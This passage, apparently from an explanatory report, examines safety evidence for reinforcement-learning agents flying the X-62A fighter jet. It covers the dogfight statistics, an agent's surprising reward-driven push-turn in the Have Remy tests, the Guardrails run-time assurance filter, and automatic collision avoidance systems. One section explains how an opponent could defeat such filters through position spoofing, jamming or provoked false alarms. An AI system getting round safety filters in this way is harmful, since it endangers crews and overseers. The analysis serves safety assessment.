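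Four seconds is enough for a practised pilot who knows the turn is a mistake. But in a dogfight the agent is supposed to turn towards its opponent, so the first seconds of a fatal turn may look like good tactics. By the time the pilot can tell the difference, the situation may be close to the 1.1-second case. At these speeds, a safety pilot can help only by acting early, at a distance or angle agreed before the flight.

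According to DefenseScoop, Kendall argued in December 2023 that people could supervise an agent in combat but would lose if they tried to intervene. If he is right, the speed that makes a learned agent valuable also means that people cannot rely on taking over to protect against its mistakes at close range.

### What the dogfights left out

In May 2025, Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, called the X-62A programme's progress groundbreaking. But he was concerned that it had taken tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of experts to fly one specially built jet, and that later drones would face far harder conditions. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat.

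The lack of sensors matters most for the risk of collision. The agent in the dogfights did not have to find its opponent, because the opponent sent it all the information it needed. Search estimates that this came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second that a computer must first interpret. The crewed F-16 was therefore cooperative traffic even while it played the enemy. The agent's ability to keep clear of an aircraft that reports its own position is weak evidence that it could keep clear of one that conceals it.

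Search also lists ways sensors can fail. A radar warning receiver can report threats that do not exist, a radar can give ambiguous readings of range and speed, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against the sky. Without satellite navigation, an aircraft may have to rely on inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's measured accelerations and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error reaches 2,000 feet after about 25 minutes. If two aircraft share positions with errors this large, they could be on a collision course while their reported positions are a safe distance apart.

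His own contribution was Tunnel, a small, free training program that puts an agent in control of a simulated F-16 inside a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide and high. Researchers using it need days instead of months to change what the agent can sense. Tunnel is a tool for finding weaknesses early, but it did not supply the missing flight evidence.

### Have Remy: surprising manoeuvres in flight

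In the autumn of 2025, students at the Test Pilot School flight-tested agents that had learned to dodge missiles. The project, Have Remy, was a collaboration with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the threat was a surface-to-air missile. The missile existed only as data, so the flights tested flying but not detection.

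Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations whose properties it varied at random. The small interceptor in the first section learned in a similar way. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America, a US aerospace society's magazine, that the hope was that the real world would fall somewhere within those variations. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, where the students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five agents then flew the real jet, on about six flights.

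Most manoeuvres were familiar, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, but some were not. Wang recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled back. The force on the wings acted towards the belly of the aircraft and carried it left. The crew floated out of their seats through a wide turn that ended in a dive.

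This is the clearest public example of a learned agent surprising the crew of a full-size fighter. The manoeuvre was harmless and may have been a reasonable way to avoid a missile. It could be dangerous near another aircraft, because pilots judge where a neighbour is about to go partly from its bank. A wingman on the left would have seen the jet tilt away and then come closer. It is less certain why the agent flew this way. A reward for surviving a missile need not include the crew's comfort, so an agent may use a push that a person would avoid. The participants did not say whether this agent had made the same turn in the simulator, so it is unclear whether the real aircraft's behaviour contributed.

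Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) counts more than 100 test points, meaning separate planned trials within the flights, and claims that the agents' skill carried over robustly from simulation. The Air Force participants agreed that it had carried over. Neither published a measure of the difference between simulation and flight. The company said it could recreate an agent's real behaviour in its simulator, correct the software and send an update to the aircraft within hours. It also tested monitoring software that checks whether an agent is flying as it did in simulation. Such a monitor could be valuable if it warns of differences in time, but it would not catch an odd turn that the agent had also made in the simulator.

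### HAVE HEAT: a live sensor and a live target

The HAVE HEAT flights in April 2026 closed part of the gap that Search had described. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat without sending out a signal. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the pod tracked a real T-38 training jet and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the jet. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights.

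DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes the pod's data as noisy. The switch to live sensor data matters for collision risk because an agent that tracks another aircraft with its own sensor depends on that sensor instead of on the other aircraft's position reports. An infrared sensor measures direction directly but has to estimate distance when used alone, and an agent most needs the distance when deciding how late it can turn away.

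HAVE HEAT narrowed one of Search's four gaps, the one about real sensors, for one sensor and one type of target. It did little to narrow the gap about contested airspace, since neither the company nor the Air Force mentions jamming, decoys or lost navigation. It may have slightly narrowed the gap about uncooperative opponents, because the T-38 did not have to supply the data that guided the agent. But neither the company nor the Air Force said whether the T-38 tried to escape, how close the jets came or how many attempts failed. Have Remy had already gone beyond air-to-air combat, although only against simulated missiles.

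The Air Force plans further tests with more information sources. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the jet will next receive a radar, more computing power and modern data links. A parallel project in April, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules that keep an agent within limits set by its users.

### Which flights the safety claims cover

Officials have made several reassuring statements about the X-62A, and news reports often run them together. Each applies to a particular set of flights.

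| Claim | Flights it covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots never had to take control from the agent (Hefron, in Air & Space Forces Magazine) | The flights before the dogfights | How often a safety trip did so |
| Pilots did not have to use the safety switch (Kohler) | The dogfights of September 2023 | How many flights and passes these were |
| No violations of the training rules (a speaker in DARPA's video, in The War Zone) | "This test campaign" | Whether that means all the ACE flights up to September 2023 or only the dogfights |
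| Neither person aboard touched the controls (Task & Purpose) | Kendall's flight in May 2024 | The other flights of 2024 |
| Crews took over when a run ended or the agent exceeded safety limits (Aerospace America) | Have Remy, autumn 2025 | How many runs ended because of a limit |

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin report successful intercepts for HAVE HEAT, but no claim has appeared that its flights took place without an intervention.

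The wording about the safety switch does not rule out safety trips, which disconnect the agent automatically, without the pilot using the switch. Nobody has published the number of trips. That number would be more informative than the absence of takeovers because it would show how often the agents approached a limit.

Sources also disagree about which flights the number 21 includes. The Defense Department gives 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that all 21 came before the dogfights, while Kohler mentions the number alongside the dogfights without separating them. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* went further than any official by concluding from the clean record that the agent had flown as safely as a human pilot, but a few weeks of obeying the rules cannot support that conclusion.

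### How much 21 clean flights can prove

Suppose, generously, that the claim about training rules covers all 21 flights, and call any violation a failure. Suppose also that each flight has the same unknown chance p of a failure, independent of the others. The chance of n clean flights in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean run unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

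(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A record of 21 flights with no rule broken is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a violation rate of up to about 0.13, or roughly one flight in eight. The true rate may be far lower, but 21 flights are too few to show it.

By the same formula, a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 flights (p = 0.00001) requires about 300,000 flights without a failure. The Air Force is converting six more F-16s to carry learned agents, and DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was already flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. If all six flew twice a day, every day of the year, they would need about 68 years to complete that many flights.

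The calculation also assumes that every flight used the same software. The ACE team changed its software almost daily, and several developers supplied agents, so the 21 flights tested many versions. For a version that flew only once, the bound is 95 percent, which is almost uninformative. The count of 100,000 changed lines does not measure how much the versions differed, because retraining can alter a policy's behaviour without changing any code, and many of the changed lines may have had nothing to do with how the jet manoeuvred.

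A failure rate measured in tests also applies only to future flights that resemble those tests. At Edwards, the opponent reported its position, the testers chose the starting geometry, and everyone wanted both aircraft to land safely. An enemy deliberately chooses conditions that are unfavourable to the agent. Even 300,000 flights at Edwards without a failure would not establish the failure rate of an agent whose opponent is jamming its navigation.

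Engineers also rely on simulation. The agents had flown billions of simulated runs, and a few real flights can make those runs stronger evidence if they show that the simulator is accurate. This is the best argument for small test programmes, and Gray made a version of it when he told Copp that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". But it depends on measuring the differences between simulation and flight, and those results remain unpublished. The argument also applies only to situations that the simulator includes. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, acknowledged in 2024 that no civil or military procedure existed for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems.

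### The choice of dogfighting and the human record

In response to the complaint that a dogfight with a friendly F-16 is unlike war, the programme's leaders say they were not trying to prove that an agent was ready for combat. According to Gray, dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that testing learned agents in the air could begin, and the lessons apply to any other task. Dogfighting suits testing because it is fast, the opponent makes independent decisions, and written training rules already define unsafe behaviour, so violations would have been easy to catch. The claim that the lessons apply elsewhere is sound for the test methods, such as the safety trips and the staged build-up. It is less convincing for the agents' good behaviour, which may not carry over to a task with different rewards and sensors.

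Dogfighting is dangerous for human pilots too. Valpiani cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16 and F/A-18 pilots over the last few decades. On 7 June 2016, two F-16s collided head-on during night training near Louisville, Georgia, according to the *United States Air Force Accident Investigation Board Report*. Both pilots ejected with minor injuries. In another accident, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, an instructor demonstrating a night intercept approached too fast and with too little separation, and hit a target aircraft that was not manoeuvring. Investigators blamed overconfidence, fatigue and poor discipline, among other factors.

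A learned agent does not get tired and might avoid some of these accidents. Whether it would collide less often overall is unknown, because Valpiani's figure is given without the number of flights. Suppose human pilots collide once in 10,000 dogfight training flights. Showing that an agent does no worse would take about 30,000 flights without a collision, all with the same software and against opponents as varied as those human pilots meet.

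## A safety filter that overrides the pilot or the agent

Flight tests alone would take decades to show that a learned agent is safe, and they would have to start again each time the agent was retrained. Run-time assurance can avoid this because engineers check the system that keeps the aircraft within set limits, rather than the agent itself. In September 2024 one such system, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A while the pilot deliberately tried to break its limits, and the aircraft never went below its altitude floor or entered forbidden airspace. But the commands came from a human pilot rather than a learned agent, and Guardrails did not have to avoid a second aircraft.

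The filter works without trusting the agent. It still depends on a correct model of the aircraft, correct sensing and an available escape manoeuvre, all of which an opponent can attack.

### From a switch to a filter

The simplest form of run-time assurance has two controllers, a monitor and a switch. The primary controller, either a pilot or a learned agent, flies the aircraft until the monitor detects that a limit is near. The switch then passes control to a backup controller, which only flies an escape. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the method, calls this the Simplex architecture. The X-62A's older safety trips also switch control, with the safety pilot as the backup.

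As with the trips, engineers can replace the agent without rechecking the monitor and the backup. Checking those two is also easier than checking the agent would be, because the backup has no mission to carry out.

However, if a switch returns control to the agent as soon as the danger has passed, and the agent heads for the limit again, control may jump back and forth many times. This effect, called chatter, can wear out the machinery that moves the control surfaces. Engineers can prevent it by leaving the backup in control until the aircraft reaches a set condition, but that interrupts the agent's task for longer. Guardrails uses another solution that Hobbs and colleagues mention, gradually mixing the two controllers' commands as the aircraft nears the limit.

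### The safe set

The tutorial gives the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the aircraft he is following. If d is the distance between them in metres, the rule is

d − 30 ≥ 0.

A wingman 31 metres away and closing at 50 metres per second still complies with the separation rule, but no command can stop him from breaking it. A filter that checked only the current distance would act too late.

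The room he needs depends on his closing speed v and on the rate a at which he can reduce it. If he only slows down and does not turn, he needs v²/2a metres, so the rule becomes

d − 30 ≥ v² / 2a.

A pilot flying at 50 metres per second must start slowing down 280 metres away, assuming a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A turn or a climb might need less room.

States that pass the stricter test form the safe set. From any state in this set, at least one available series of commands keeps the aircraft within its limits from then on. From a state that obeys the 30-metre rule but lies outside the safe set, a later violation is inevitable.

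The safe set follows from school physics for a wingman closing in a straight line, but it is much harder to find for an aircraft that also rolls, turns and climbs. Engineers can calculate a set before the flight and store it, but it is usually smaller than necessary, so the filter intervenes too often. Alternatively, they can choose one escape manoeuvre and have the aircraft's computer simulate it repeatedly during the flight, each time from the current state. If the simulated escape stays within the limits and ends in a condition that the aircraft can safely maintain, such as circling, the current state is in the safe set.

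Simulating the escape works for complicated aircraft, but small errors in the starting position or the model grow the longer the simulated escape lasts.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how much room is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a function that grows with h and is zero when h is zero. Take h as a margin in metres and α(h) as h/2. With 100 metres left, the margin may shrink by up to 50 metres per second. With 10 metres left it may shrink by only 5 metres per second, and at the edge it may not shrink at all.

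The usual filter picks the permitted command that is closest to the one the agent asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to the condition on dh/dt.

Here u stands for the commands sent to the aircraft. A command that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

Finding dh/dt takes a lot of computation when h comes from a simulated escape, because the computer has to calculate how the whole escape would change if each of the aircraft's variables changed slightly. Guardrails avoids this calculation by blending.

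### How Guardrails works

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built from a simplified model of the aircraft, a function h for the aircraft's limits and a backup manoeuvre. The model has eight variables: roll, pitch, heading, two map coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor, which the crew feels as g. The filter controls the aircraft by commanding roll rate and load factor.

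Every limit has its own h. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height above the floor. For a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, the team converted the distance to the boundary into a time to collision. The overall h is the smallest of these values, so the nearest limit determines it.

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn to whichever side is shorter. Turning round takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and staying level keeps it between its floor and its ceiling. The software simulates this turn from the current state and calculates

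h_I = min(h_b at the end of the turn, the smallest h along the way).

The value h_b is at least zero once the aircraft has completed the turn, so h_I is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began its escape now. This margin can be zero while the aircraft is still kilometres from the geofence.

Guardrails then blends the pilot's or agent's command with that of the backup:

u = (1 − λ) u_desired + λ u_backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I)).

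The positive number β sets how sharply the filter comes in as h_I falls. With β = 1, λ is 0.05 when h_I is 3, about 0.5 when h_I is 0.7, and 1 when h_I is 0. Engineers have to choose β to suit the units of h, because a value of 3 could mean three seconds or three feet.

In an invented example, a pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards the geofence, and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. At h_I = 3 the aircraft receives 56 degrees per second towards the geofence, so the pilot hardly notices the filter. At 0.7 the command drops to about 20. At 0.29 the two commands cancel, and at 0 the aircraft rolls away from the geofence at the backup's full 20 degrees per second. If the pilot commands 120 degrees per second instead, the commands cancel at 0.15, nearer the edge but still inside it.

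Blending can weaken a safe command because the weight λ depends only on h_I, not on whether the desired command is dangerous. If an agent were already turning away more sharply than the backup, blending would weaken its turn near the edge, whereas the usual barrier-function filter would let a safe command through.

### Why the guarantee follows

If the whole backup manoeuvre is safe from the current state, and the aircraft can stay safe after the turn ends, then the rest of the manoeuvre is safe from any later point along it. Flying the backup manoeuvre therefore keeps the aircraft in the safe set.

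At the edge of the set, h_I is zero and λ is 1, so the agent's command has no weight and the aircraft flies only the backup manoeuvre, which does not take it out of the set. The aircraft cannot leave without reaching the edge, because h_I changes continuously.

The argument doesn't depend on the agent's training or aims. It requires only mild technical assumptions about how smoothly the agent's commands vary, so it would hold for a badly trained network or a pilot who wanted to crash.

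But the proof covers only the aircraft as modelled, so the guarantee no longer applies if the real one turns more widely, measures its position wrongly or starts outside the safe set. How the escape should end also depends on the shape of the geofence. After turning away from a single straight geofence, an aircraft can keep flying away from it. In an enclosed area it would eventually reach the opposite side, so an escape that ends in a circle would be better.

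### How early the filter must act

The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle of bank. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, R is 40,000 / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence must start turning at least that far away, almost 12 seconds before it would cross, and it needs extra time to roll into the turn. The full 180 degrees takes about 37 seconds.

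A steeper bank tightens the turn. At 75 degrees the radius is only 1.1 kilometres, but the crew feels 3.9 g instead of 2 g. Halving the speed has a larger effect, cutting the radius to a quarter.

The aircraft in the 2023 dogfights came within about 0.6 kilometres of each other. At that distance, a level turn with a radius of 2.4 kilometres is far too slow an escape. A filter for dogfights would need a quicker backup manoeuvre, probably one that also uses climbs and dives.

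### The flights of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed 14 test points in five flights and believe these were the first flights of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

In the load test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed them. Guardrails enforced these limits without a backup manoeuvre by cutting off any command outside the range. The measured load still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. In the model, the load moves smoothly towards the commanded value and never overshoots it, but the real aircraft's controls behave in a more complicated way. The team could have allowed for this difference with an extra margin.

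For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started at just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed between these limits. Throughout the test, λ remained below 1, so the pilot kept some control.

While the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently as λ rose and fell. A sharper blend or a stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the team thought it more important to leave the pilot some authority. The filter also began to act relatively far above the floor. Neither problem is serious for an aircraft on its own, but in a tight formation the neighbouring pilot would also have to predict the bobbing.

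In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the geofence. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the boundary but did not cross it. Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot dived so that the aircraft would reach the geofence and the altitude floor at about the same time. In the last, a ten-minute test, he repeatedly tried to break the geofence, floor and load limits, but the aircraft exceeded only the load limit, and only slightly.

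The team counts all 14 test points as successes, which is fair for altitude and position but a little generous for load. The results come from the developers, and Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns such methods into products. Fourteen successes alone would also be weak statistical evidence, but they are more useful as a check that the simplified model was close enough to the real aircraft for the proof to be relevant.

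### What the flights did not show

A human pilot flew every test, although the paper's introduction describes Guardrails supervising both pilots and AI-based flight controllers. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good but imperfect substitute for a bad agent. An agent may change its commands fifty times a second, much faster than a pilot can move the stick, and the simplified model of the controls may be less accurate for such rapid changes. An agent trained without the filter may also react oddly when the aircraft does not follow its commands.

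The model does not include wind. A steady wind of 20 metres per second towards the geofence would carry the aircraft about 380 metres further during the 2.4-kilometre turn, so a filter that began the escape at the last moment would let the aircraft cross. Guardrails intervenes gradually and earlier, which leaves some room, but the guarantee does not cover this drift. Engineers can instead require the escape to work across a range of possible winds, but the filter then has to intervene earlier.

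Singletary and colleagues defend the simple model by noting that similar filters have worked on drones and legged robots with even cruder models. This defence is reasonable when the limit is a line on a map and a wide margin has little downside, but it is less convincing for two aircraft flying a few dozen metres apart. The model also takes the aircraft's speed as given, yet in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

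The team also leaves avoiding nearby aircraft to future work. They propose using a backup controller that flies an evasive manoeuvre and including the distance between the two aircraft in h.

### HAVE HOLIDAYS

The HAVE HOLIDAYS programme tested its safety rules in April 2026 and may have tested a learned agent under a filter at the same time. Kohler writes that the X-62A also received an autonomous agent from a developer other than the main contractor.

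He lists the agent and the rules as separate items and does not say that the rules ever corrected that agent. Aerospace Testing International covered the programme in August 2026 but added no results. Neither account gives the number of flights, the limits, the method behind the rules or how often the rules intervened, so it is unknown whether they resemble Guardrails or covered distance from other aircraft.

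### A neural network in formation

The most detailed public study of a filter to prevent collisions between two aircraft is a hazard analysis done before any flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter based on control barrier functions would prevent a collision and keep the aircraft inside the test range.

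The method starts from the losses that the testers want to avoid and works back to their causes. One loss is a damaged or destroyed aircraft. A hazard that can lead to it is flying closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation, so the safety constraint is to keep that separation. As a formula, this is

√((E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²) − ρ ≥ 0,

where E, N and U are positions to the east, to the north and upwards, W is the wingman, L the lead aircraft and ρ the minimum distance. As in the 30-metre example, the filter has to enforce a stricter version that allows for closing speed. Three of the six positions in the formula come from the other aircraft, which reports them by radio.

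The analysts then went through the commands and messages in the system and asked what would happen if each was wrong, missing, early or late. They found many ways for the filter itself to cause or allow a collision:

- The position report is wrong, and the filter keeps the wingman away from a place where the lead aircraft is not.
- The calculation takes too long, and the safe command arrives late.
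- The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots.
- Someone switches the filter back on when the two aircraft are already too close.
- No safe command exists.

The analysts propose checking whether each report is plausible, duplicating important parts, synchronising the clocks and warning the safety pilot. For several of the faults, including those where the filter has no safe command to give, they would have the safety pilot take over.

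A filter also does not protect against dangers that nobody has written into it. The turbulent wake of the lead aircraft can make a wingman lose control, but the proposed filter has no information about the wake and might steer the wingman into it. The analysis leaves this danger to the safety pilot as well. The network would learn in training to stay out of the wake, but nothing would enforce this in flight.

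The safety pilot is valuable because he can look out of the window and notice that the instruments are wrong. An uncrewed wingman would need another independent way to check where its neighbour is, and a plan for when it loses track of the neighbour altogether. The paper suggests holding course, circling, returning to base or flying to a distant point, but notes that planning for every scenario is difficult.

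### A limit that moves

Unlike a geofence, another aircraft moves during the escape. To simulate an escape from a possible collision, the filter must therefore predict the other aircraft's position at every moment until the escape ends.

In five seconds, an aircraft turning at 3 g can end up 375 metres to the side of its predicted path. Over the 37 seconds of the level turn, a prediction is of little use. A filter that allowed for everything the neighbour might do would rule out most close formations, because in the first section's example, a 3 g turn closed a gap of 150 metres in 3.2 seconds.

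In Have Leash, the lead pilot solves this problem by flying a planned manoeuvre with only small deviations. The tests would be flown in daylight and good weather, with no other traffic nearby and no opponent. Under these conditions the filter can assume that the lead aircraft will fly predictably and still allow the wingman to come close. That assumption would fail if a friendly aircraft had to dodge a missile, or if an enemy deliberately flew unpredictably.

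### How an opponent can attack the filter

An opponent can feed the filter a false position. A plausibility check would probably catch a sudden jump but could miss a slow drift. Search gives an inertial navigation error of 0.8 nautical miles an hour, or about 0.4 metres per second. A false satellite signal that drifts no faster than this would be hard to distinguish from the normal disagreement between satellite and inertial navigation. After ten minutes at that rate, it would have shifted the aircraft's estimated position, and therefore the filter's boundaries, by about 250 metres.

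Battle damage can make the model wrong. An aircraft with a damaged wing may be unable to hold 60 degrees of bank, so its real turning circle would be wider than the simulated one. Engineers can update the model in flight if they can measure the damage quickly enough.

A fixed backup manoeuvre is easier to check than one a computer invents on the spot, but it is also predictable, so an enemy who knows it can wait where the turn will lead. Several aircraft could also force a drone into a position from which every available turn breaks some limit.

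How exposed the filter is depends on the limit:

| Limit | What the filter has to know | Tested in September 2024 | How an opponent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | The aircraft's own load and how it responds to commands | Yes, with slight overshoots | Damage to the aircraft |
| Altitude | Its height and how it climbs and turns | Yes | Damage, or a false height if the aircraft relies on satellite navigation |
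| Geofence | Its position on the map | Yes | Jamming or spoofing |
| Distance from another aircraft | Both positions and the other's next moves | No | Jamming, spoofing, hiding or unpredictable turns |

The limit that matters most for a mid-air collision therefore depends more than the others on outside information, and it is the one Guardrails has not been shown to enforce.

Jamming also misleads pilots and agents, so a filter in contested airspace may still be better than none. The filter could still keep the aircraft from overloading its wings when navigation is jammed. Engineers could also design the filter to widen its margins when the aircraft's estimate of its position becomes less certain. This would reduce the chance of a collision but leave the agent less room to fight.

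The quality of the agent still matters when a filter is in place. Hobbs and colleagues warn in their tutorial that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the primary controller and does not replace it. An agent that keeps pushing against its limits will spend much of its time at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model or the sensors could take it outside. Training the agent with the filter on might reduce this problem, but how best to do so was still an open research question when Hobbs and colleagues wrote.

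The filter's limits may be a problem in combat, where an aircraft held to 4 g may be unable to dodge a missile that it could escape at 8 g. The tutorial recommends letting operators adjust the safety margins and switch the system off, partly because pilots trust a system more if they can do so. It also warns that false alarms destroy this trust. An opponent who can provoke enough unnecessary interventions may therefore lead operators to switch the filter off.

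## Automatic collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Guardrails has not yet kept a jet away from another aircraft, but military engineers have worked on that problem since 2000. They started from a system for the simpler problem of avoiding the ground. That system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), entered service on US F-16s in 2014 and has saved at least 11 aircraft. Its air-to-air counterpart, Auto ACAS, steered two real F-16s apart in 2003, but apparently no operational fighter carries it. Both are forms of run-time assurance built from hand-written software, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from their use with human pilots.

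### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft would clear the ground if its escape began now. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the steps:

1. The computer locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of terrain heights.
2. It scans the part of the map ahead and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This reduces the landscape to a single profile.
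3. It predicts the recovery path, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a straight climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, its load and the available thrust.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over and flies the recovery. Air Force Reserve Command describes an abrupt roll to upright and a pull that lasts until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.
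5. The system returns control to the pilot.

A fixed minimum height would not work as the trigger, because the height a jet needs to recover varies. At a constant 250 metres per second, a jet in a 30-degree dive loses about 210 metres during a 5 g pull-out. In a 60-degree dive it loses about 750 metres, plus another 217 metres for every second it spends rolling upright.

### Measuring nuisance activations

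A nuisance activation is one that the pilot did not need. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three design rules for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and it cannot prevent collisions when it is off.

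To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery too early, the developers had them fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The nuisance budget is the time between the comfort limit and the last moment at which a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground. If the system activates within this interval, it can prevent a crash without annoying the pilot.

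Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground. Time is a better measure because it accounts for speed and dive angle. The test crews also used time to control their risk. Under Skoog's plan, the first runs left at least four seconds to spare, and later ones three, two and finally one and a half. Crews stopped reducing the margin if they reached their comfort limit sooner.

According to Air Combat Command, the research tests had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure by the autumn of 2010. By the formula used earlier for the X-62A, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* reports that, on the last flight, an observer saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor, and there was no nuisance activation.

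### Aircraft and pilots saved

Official counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by automatic ground collision avoidance differ, and the pages that give them are mostly undated. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The highest count, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, comes from the Air Force Safety Center in about 2022, as reported in EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*.

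The disagreement is partly about what counts as a save. In one of the F-22 cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three as a save, a flight over Alaska in June 2020 in which a disoriented pilot had rolled to 135 degrees and was diving at about 600 miles per hour. The automatic recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.

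The saves are strong evidence for the system because they happened in ordinary service. But these pilots had lost consciousness, their bearings or their awareness of the ground, and none of them wanted to dive. A learned agent that dived because of a flaw in its reward might do so again as soon as it regained control. It would also have no comfort limit, so it might routinely fly inside the margin that the developers measured with people.

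All active F-22s, nearly all the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had the system, according to the Safety Center. Work on the F-16 fleet continues (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026). Israel has signed a contract to fit its F-16s with a system that takes control even if the pilot is unconscious (Maariv, *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*).

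Older jets are harder to equip with Auto GCAS. Taiwan's upgraded F-16s still lacked it when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) explains that their analogue flight controls must first be replaced with partly digital ones. The defence minister promised to start fitting the system by the end of 2026 and finish a year later. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system would not have worked if the mission computer had failed.

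### Auto ACAS and the exchange of escape paths

Auto ACAS, a joint US-Swedish project, accounts for the movement of nearby aircraft by comparing escape paths. Sundqvist and Persson (2002) describe the method in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering*.

Each aircraft's computer calculates the path the aircraft would fly if it had to escape now, and reserves a volume of space around it. The size of this volume depends on the wingspan, the uncertainty of the aircraft's position and the accuracy of the prediction. The computer sends the path and the size of the volume to the other aircraft over a data link. Both computers choose escape directions that keep the paths as far apart as possible. As long as the reserved volumes do not touch, the aircraft can still escape and the pilots keep control. When the volumes are about to touch, both autopilots fly the transmitted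 escape paths.

An escape path is easier to predict than a pilot's next move because a computer flies it in a prescribed way. So Auto ACAS, like Guardrails, does not need to predict what a learned agent will do next. It still has to allow for the delay of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds between the computers, but even an unexpected 9 g turn takes an aircraft only about 11 metres off its expected path in half a second.

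In Saab's simulations, each aircraft had a wingspan of 8 metres and a position uncertainty of 24 metres. The escapes used up to 5.5 g and began very late:

| Encounter | Distance when the escape began | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both at Mach 0.8 | 1,050 m | 69 m |
| Crossing from the side, both at Mach 0.8 | 770 m | 44 m |
| Overtaking, Mach 0.8 behind Mach 0.6 | 170 m | 61 m |
| Both in 9 g turns | 600 m | 100 m |

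Auto ACAS did not activate when the experimenters repeated the encounters with the aircraft offset by more than 45 metres. Eight pilots then flew 150 simulator runs, including air combat and reconstructions of past accidents, and the system prevented every collision.

Airliners carry a different system, TCAS, which warns pilots while their aircraft are still miles apart. In fighters, it would sound constant alarms during formation flight or a dogfight.

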